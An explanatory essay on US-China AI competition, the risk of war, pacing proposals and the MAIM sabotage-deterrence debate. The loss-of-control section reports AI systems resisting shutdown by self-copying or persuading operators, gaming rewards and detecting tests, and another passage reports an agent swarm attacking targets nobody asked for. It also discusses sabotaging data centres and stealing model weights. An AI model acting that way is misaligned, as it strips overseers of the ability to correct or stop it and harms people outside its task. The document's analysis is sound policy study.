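# AI rivalry between states and the risk of conflict: uncertain control and the role of human intervention

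## How rivalry over a technology can lead to war, and what control of AI means

The United States and China, both nuclear powers, are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that competition resembles earlier contests over computers or aircraft, with companies selling products and armies and ministries adopting them. Scholars of war worry about where the technology may be heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) If the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the others, every state has a reason to hurry and to stop any rival that is ahead.

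President Donald Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a slogan quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Several nations have given assurances that people, not machines, will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but Rendall et al. doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. Beyond the rivalry itself, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably control the most capable systems, and whether a human will be able to make the decision, or correct or stop the systems, when it matters.

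### Why states that want safety can end up fighting

Even a state that wants only its own safety can frighten its neighbours, because many of the steps it takes to protect itself make them less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem and uses naval power as one example. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers saw Germany's new fleet as an offensive weapon and their own as no threat to Germany, but the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

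The dilemma eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then arm without alarming others. It worsens when attacking is easier than defending, because states then buy more arms, react to ambiguous signs and have a reason to strike first. It also depends heavily on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting a rival. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could live with a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The current debate about AI repeats much of that disagreement.

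An arms race is not yet a war, though. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to war. The security dilemma does not explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon found two explanations convincing for why even sensible leaders might fail to do so.

One cause of war is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that rivals do not, and they have a motive to bluff, because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan understood the military balance much better than Russia did. Russian leaders were confident of their strength and refused to make concessions. Japan could not easily correct them, because they would have had no reason to believe a mere claim that Japan could win, and explaining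 how it planned to do so might have spoiled the plan.

The other is the commitment problem. A state cannot credibly promise not to use power that it will hold later, because no authority above states can enforce the promise. A state in decline may therefore prefer a preventive attack, which uses force now to stop a rival from growing stronger. (A pre-emptive attack instead responds to an attack that seems imminent.) In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown, even if it expects no invasion. This can happen even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. In 1914, Germany watched Russian power rise. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever it had promised. Fearon thinks this fear contributed to the war by making Berlin more willing to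 take risks in a crisis that had other causes too.

Bargaining is even harder when the dispute is over a source of power, because a state that gives it up will be weaker in the next negotiation. Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939 largely because it did not trust him to stop there. Advanced chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan, are plausibly a source of power in the same way.

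### What AI adds

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (2025), by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies Fearon's two reasons to AI. AI aggravates the problem of private information because a rival's AI capabilities are hard to measure. A state can estimate a rival's data centres fairly well from satellite images and public records, but it is much harder to learn which algorithms run inside or what the resulting systems can do, especially if developers keep their best models in-house. Spies in the rival's leading project would reduce this uncertainty.

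Fearon's framework does not quite cover a state's uncertainty about its own strength. Japan in 1904 had a fair idea of how good its army was, but an AI developer may not know how good its own system is because, as Rendall and colleagues complain, tests of AI capability are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments can then disagree about who is stronger without either hiding anything. Sarah Kreps, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sees the main danger in this long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. More openness would probably help, but Delaney is not sure, because a state that learned more about its rival's progress might become more frightened.

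Sudden progress in AI could worsen the commitment problem. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and some researchers expect this to accelerate progress until capability jumps within a short time, an "intelligence explosion". The first state to get there might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. Delaney puts the chance of this above 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone, though this is a personal estimate not based on a model. The argument that such a state would not be bound by its earlier promises is stronger than this estimate. Treaties hold partly because other states can shun or punish whoever breaks them, and no state could effectively punish one with a decisive strategic advantage.

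Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring such an advantage. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that AGI will not overturn the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a state that falls behind can still destroy the state ahead, and it has much less reason to attack early. Nobody has experience with superintelligence that could settle the question. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

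AI makes it hard for states to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as Jervis hoped they might, because the same system serves civil and military ends. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese national programmes aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and that the country's military and security agencies have long sought it for both defence and attack. A single model can serve many of these uses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese general-purpose model that anyone can download, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits. A government cannot tell from the outside of a rival's new data centre what the machines inside will do. Whether AI on balance favours attackers is still in dispute.

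The two powers can also be drawn into a war that others started. Most research on AI and war looks only at direct confrontation between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider this too narrow in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Civil and proxy wars can draw in outside powers that back opposite sides, and they give states a place to try out military AI. Faster decisions also leave an outside power less time to restrain the side it backs. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang conclude that such wars are likely to raise the risk of great-power conflict, but they don't estimate by how much.

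### Three things "human intervention" can mean

In military affairs, human intervention means a person approving or stopping an action, such as a missile launch. The person needs the authority, information and time to approve, change or stop what an AI system recommends or carries out. An officer with full authority but only a few seconds to decide has very little ability to intervene. States may also be tempted to remove the person from the decision. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

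Among AI developers, "control of AI" usually means the ability to correct an AI system or shut it down. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence. They argue that almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid shutdown, and that it might copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it on. Their argument concerns a system far more capable than present ones, but the narrower evidence from current AI points the same way. Some systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek, and frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

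Human intervention can also mean one state forcibly stopping another state's AI project, even if the system is working as its owners intended. In a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises a proposal for great powers to use cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure, to keep it from racing to superintelligence.

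Public statements often fail to distinguish between these meanings of control. A promise that a human will decide on every nuclear launch is worth having, but it does not help a company shut down a misbehaving system, and it does not rule out sabotage.

### Control of a system and control of the competition

The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to control of a system, meaning that an AI does what its owner wants, or to control of the competition, meaning that states can limit what they build and how fast they build it.

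Controlling AI and preventing war between states are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Two governments with perfectly obedient AI could still go to war, and obedience might make war more likely. In a race between two states, the one behind (the laggard) fears the superintelligence of the one ahead (the frontrunner) because the frontrunner could direct it. Similarly, a treaty that both states kept would not repair a faulty AI system that was already running.

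The two kinds of control affect each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Conversely, if nobody can control a superintelligence, winning the race brings no dominance, because the power would lie with the system rather than the state that built it. Leaders who believed this would have less to gain from racing.

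### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

American companies lead in AI, but the size of their lead depends on how it is measured. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Part of the increase probably comes from the test, because the current version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent, and Chinese models do worse on both. The most recent increase is harder to explain this way. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

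Other measures had shown China catching up shortly before. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%.

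Measuring a lead in months is more useful for judging the risk of war than measuring it in points or percentages, because months give some idea of how long the lead would last. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, to be about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December in overall capability and one from February in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the best downloadable models four to five months behind on a set of narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. So the lead is short, but it has probably grown since the summer. These comparisons cover only released models. Unreleased systems might matter more in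 a crisis, and outsiders know little about them.

Computing power is far more unevenly divided. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. China's strength lies partly in its number of firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

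The United States and China may not be racing towards the same goal. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They find American policy inconsistent as well. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Even so, if Beijing comes to believe that Washington is racing, it may feel compelled to race too, which is an example of the security dilemma.

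### Four positions and five questions

There are four main positions on what states should do. The first is that the United States and its allies should stay ahead and use their lead to gain time for safety and to bargain from strength. The second, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states should deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. The third is that states should agree to halt the development of superintelligence, either for a time or until stated conditions are met. The fourth is that states should reassure their rivals and make their own societies resilient enough to live with a competitor's progress.

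Their holders disagree about values to some extent, but mostly about how states and machines would behave:

- Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?
- How does doubt about control change the decision to race?
- Does a human in military decisions prevent unwanted escalation?
- When an AI acts without orders, can a rival tell an accident from an attack?
- Can rival states trust each other's promises about AI?

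## The case for staying ahead

Some people who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI simply want to win. Others want a lead large enough to let the leader be careful, and their argument is harder to dismiss. They argue that advanced AI will determine which states are economically and militarily strong, so a lead held by an authoritarian rival would be dangerous. In their view, if only one side halts, the halt just changes who leads. But a side that is comfortably ahead can slow down for safety work without losing its lead, and it can negotiate from a stronger position.

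Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of this view in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected an intelligence explosion to compress many years of progress into one or less, which could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. He compared a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to the technological edge the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He worried most about a close race, in which neither side could stop to fix a safety problem. He thought that with a lead of two years rather than two months, the United States could use some of that time to make superintelligence safe, and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

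US officials mostly talk about the danger of losing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was speaking more strongly, saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have also warned that China is eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*). On this view, there is little reason to slow down. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and sides with President Trump against the companies that want to go slower.

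### Slowing down by no more than the lead

That plan comes mainly from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he was still urging democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's summary of his essay that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, instead argues that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, that progress has sped up sharply since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

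He rejects a halt. Companies would go on training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
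3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

In the second step, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, describes this limit and quotes Amodei's reasons for it. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. He thinks the Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if those projects avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

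The United States can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which is roughly four to nine months. Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is more time than his own limit on slowing down allows, so unless China agrees to slow down too, his plan needs a longer lead than the United States has.

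### Chips as the means of keeping a lead

This is why Amodei also calls for tighter US controls on hardware in the same essay that calls for a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants the United States to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic has argued for such controls for some time. Testifying for the company in the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

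The case for controlling chips rather than other targets is fairly strong. Training and running advanced models takes enormous numbers of them, and chips, unlike algorithms, cannot be copied over the internet. The technology news site The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, it is puzzling that Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs getting round the controls through smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one.

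Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that closing these gaps could give democracies a "commanding lead" by 2028. According to the blog gu-log (2026), that lead would be 12 to 24 months. This would cover the year or two Amodei wants, but it might come too late, because he estimated that the swarm he described in September 2026 could arrive in 2027. Anthropic also has an interest in the forecast, since it competes with the Chinese labs that the controls would hold back.

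In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still paired talks with China on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has ways to restrain China other than racing, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else would matter if China won.

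It is much less clear whether controls also help in negotiations. Anthropic expects a lead to give democracies more leverage in safety talks, but Beijing's first response was hostile. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony", and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang has a point, because China would have little reason to sign a pacing deal that fixed it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts this and proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual deal instead. The United States would then have to be willing to trade away some of its lead, and the officials quoted above show no sign of wanting to.

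In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer thinks that Beijing's rejection probably reflects current geopolitics, and that it could shift as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Ahead in what, and what it buys

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "ahead" is too vague to support the argument. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A higher place in a general ranking might mean very little. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

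Anthropic partly answers this by including adoption and worldwide distribution, as well as model intelligence, in its definition of a commanding lead. Defenders of the view can also argue that general capability is the right measure, because a system that is better at all kinds of research will improve weapons and cyber defences too. This seems right for very large leads but is less convincing for a lead of a few months, which might end before an army has put the better model to use.

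Military power also depends on more than models. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing. In a January 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), Amodei warned that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its industrial base, take a commanding lead. He concludes that parity is not good enough, but if industry matters that much, a modest American lead in models might not be enough either.

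Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence removes the bottleneck by designing the weapons and running the robots that build them. The argument then depends on how fast this happens and whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts. A lead that large would also be risky, because Beijing might act before the American advantage became permanent. Bauschard raises this possibility and mentions Taiwan as a place where China might move.

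### Theft and copying

A state can keep its lead only while its rivals are unable to steal it. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House collection, judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running the stolen models. Aschenbrenner had the same worry in 2024 and wanted far tighter security at American labs. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since delayed training its next model, partly to allow time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it.

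Copying also affects how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slow, Chinese companies have weaker American models to draw on, so China slows as well. The size of the effect depends on where Chinese progress comes from. A month of American delay would shorten the lead by a full month if Chinese labs advanced entirely on their own, and not at all if they could only copy. If, for illustration, half of their progress came from American models, each month of delay would shorten the lead by half a month, and a six-month lead would allow a year of delay.

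This is a good reply to people who think any slowdown would give China the lead, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the programme. If the United States stopped China from copying its models, the American lead would grow, but China's progress would depend less on those models, so each month of American delay would shrink the lead by more.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

The argument for a comfortable lead fails if the leader does not slow down. Brundage noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributed the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition.

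Some evidence now points the other way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. No security incident forced the delay, and Amodei, the CEO, said he would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Both delays matter for a company in a race, but they are short compared with the year or two that Amodei would like, and the 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic could drop.

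Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rivals that limited Anthropic most were therefore other American companies. The United States may have a lead of several months over China, but no company can use that lead to slow down alone without falling behind its American competitors, so someone has to coordinate them. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, says that the industry would have to agree on what "paced" development means and how to check it, and that government would have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a call for the tools to do this. In mid-September, Leicht thought Congress unlikely to act in time and noted that Trump had indicated he was not interested. The White House has moved a little since then. Amodei wrote in November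 that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence (here meaning AI in general) advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but someone would still have to persuade or require the companies to make that promise.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision with the companies at all. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay, and Karpf thinks this makes him the wrong person to set the pace even if his concern is sincere. Amodei could fairly answer that he asks for outside evaluators and legislation too. For now, though, the people who want to spend the lead on safety lack the power to make others join them, while the officials who have that power mostly want to keep the lead.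 (Formal models of races ask a further question, which is whether a bigger lead makes the leader more careful in the first place.)

### Kreps's argument for speed

Sarah Kreps also favours moving quickly, because she sees the ambiguous years before AGI as the most dangerous. In her chapter of the Perry World House collection, she argues that uncertainty in those years feeds the security dilemma and may lead a state to strike before it falls behind. She compares them to 1945–1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter ambiguous period would leave less time for such mistakes, whichever state is ahead.

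Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, mainly as a forecasting tool that could estimate the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a proxy war spreads. If rival governments' systems produced even roughly similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Under her proposal, states and companies would build their own systems and voluntarily adopt shared methods for testing them. She considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic.

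All this assumes moderate openness. Governments would need to see rivals' test results and the scale of their training runs, but not their code. Kreps admits that a state that shares this information while its rival hides its own could end up worse off, but she thinks tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use would help. She also admits that leaders who trust a faulty forecast could escalate by mistake, and thinks early testing and agreed procedures for errors would help with that.

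Kreps's Cold War example does not support speed very well. The crises she lists came after the atomic bomb arrived, so getting the bomb sooner would not have avoided them. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage, in the same volume, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway and there is less to gain by hurrying. A race also gives each side reasons to hide its progress, which would remove the openness her argument needs. Her argument is therefore a better case for letting rivals see more than for outrunning them.

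## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

If one state seemed about to take a permanent lead in AI, its rivals would have a strong reason to act first. People who want the United States to stay ahead treat this as a risk to manage. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed basing a strategy on this incentive in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear deterrence. The paper drew several detailed critiques, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

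### A threat to rivals whether it succeeds or fails

If one state reaches superintelligence alone and keeps control of the system, it may be able to develop new weapons faster than anyone can respond, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. It could promise to use this power peacefully, but such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for example. This is Fearon's commitment problem. If the state loses control of the system, its rivals may suffer along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they will sabotage the project before it is finished. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying. If every state reasons the same way, none will bid for dominance or have to carry out the threat.

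Doubt about control therefore strengthens the case for sabotage but weakens the case for racing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They call this "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance.

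Wildeford and Delaney doubted that it would lead there. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), they pointed out that the United States and China were only months apart, that China could probably steal an American model, and that states could protect their nuclear forces against AI-enabled attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. Even if they are wrong, MAIM can work as long as rival governments believe the gap could grow that much, and believe it early enough to act.

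Oscar Delaney later reviewed the debate and separated the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. On the prediction, he gives a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then do enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Hendrycks and Schmidt sounded more confident in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to become "the default regime".

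The recommendation can be justified with less confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja's main argument for it is that the race to superintelligence will tempt states to attack anyway, so organising the threat is better than leaving each government to improvise.

### What states would threaten

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest actions gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether they are enough.

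States are already spying. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September, three US agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). None of this is sabotage, and China may only want to catch up. Theft could make sabotage less likely, because a state that can copy the leader's models has less reason to fear being left behind.

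Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and threaten only those, so that nobody attacks a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also move towards inspections, helped by AI and by technology that verifies where chips are.

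Oddly, MAIM requires each state to leave its own projects open to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the difficulty of making security strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. Aschenbrenner wants nearly the opposite for American labs. Weaker security is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, which includes staying competitive and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

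The American government would have to restrain American companies, too. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies are planning for recursion, so the first project to cross the proposed line could well be an American one that no government ordered.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither attacks. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make this deterrence work and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

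An enemy launch is an unmistakable trigger for nuclear retaliation, but the trigger under MAIM is a stage of research that a project can approach in small steps. A government can also see missiles coming in time to react, whereas the work inside a data centre is hard to see, and its military value may be unclear even to someone watching it. Nuclear retaliation would very probably succeed, but sabotage might miss the important part of a project, and the owner might repair the damage or move the work elsewhere.

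MAIM also depends much more than MAD on keeping the response limited. MAD works because states fear total destruction, but few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre. A state that can stop a project only with heavy strikes therefore makes a less believable threat than one that can do it quietly.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he made in 2025 with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, his colleagues at the research organisation RAND. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first official policy.

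Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, though "prevention" would be the more usual word, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation, because a state that sabotages first does not need forces that survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

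They are right about the surviving forces, but it is less clear that the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged it. They also want early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line, and a state that doesn't know who sent the signal cannot tell whose demands to meet. Once they give up the comparison with MAD, the long absence of nuclear war is no longer much evidence that MAIM would work. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, is a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China.

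### Seeing what a rival is doing

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know how far its rival has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, explains why this is hard. A state might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model design and let its rival win the race.

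Counting a rival's chips and data centres reveals little about its algorithms or how efficiently it uses data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because better algorithms had allowed DeepSeek to build it with much less infrastructure than American developers used. A breakthrough of this kind might also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.

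States have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task because security at American labs is lax, while Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which makes their progress easier to track. A state can also spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Spies checking on a rival's progress look much like spies stealing its methods, so monitoring may itself raise tensions.

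Better spying would not remove all of a foreign government's uncertainty about an AI system, because the government has to judge from a distance a system that even its developers cannot measure well. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that further work on a finished model can add abilities that nobody foresaw.

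In such conditions, if state A thinks state B believes A is close to superintelligence, A may expect B to attack and decide to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM could still add to the danger. A government that overestimates its rival will probably spend more and hurry if it has no plan to attack. If it has promised to sabotage projects above some level, it may carry out that threat. Their reply works only if governments would attack even without MAIM, which is disputed.

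They also expect visibility to improve, because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is believable only if a state can already see when its rival crosses the line, and it needs the inspections to see that. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as attacks on unrelated assets, which he calls an apparently unprecedented kind of blackmail. Threatening China's trade, as Salib proposes, would be a much less violent way to gain the same leverage.

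Hendrycks and Khoja's best response is that states can begin with espionage and gradually replace it with agreed verification. That might work while labs remain easy to penetrate, but it is more plausible for China watching the United States than the reverse. How the United States would monitor Chinese labs remains largely unanswered.

### Vague red lines

Even a state with excellent intelligence on its rival has to decide when to act. Delaney describes the "salami-slicing" problem, in which the leading state adds a little computing power and makes its training runs slightly larger each time, and no single step seems to justify an attack. AI can also take over research gradually, so full automation is a less clear threshold than it sounds. AI already does much of the work, and it is hard to say how much more it would have to do before a rival should respond.

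Abecassis adds that the line is hard to draw around a particular kind of model, since a developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. If states wait until a rival has deployed automated researchers, they may have very little time left to act, because acceptable software development could quickly lead to a decisive weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid with one. Much of the law relies on words like "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour. States can start with an approximate line, discuss particular developments as they come up, and use mild sabotage as a warning if talking fails. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the move from recursion to superintelligence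 taking months or years, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it could take days or weeks.

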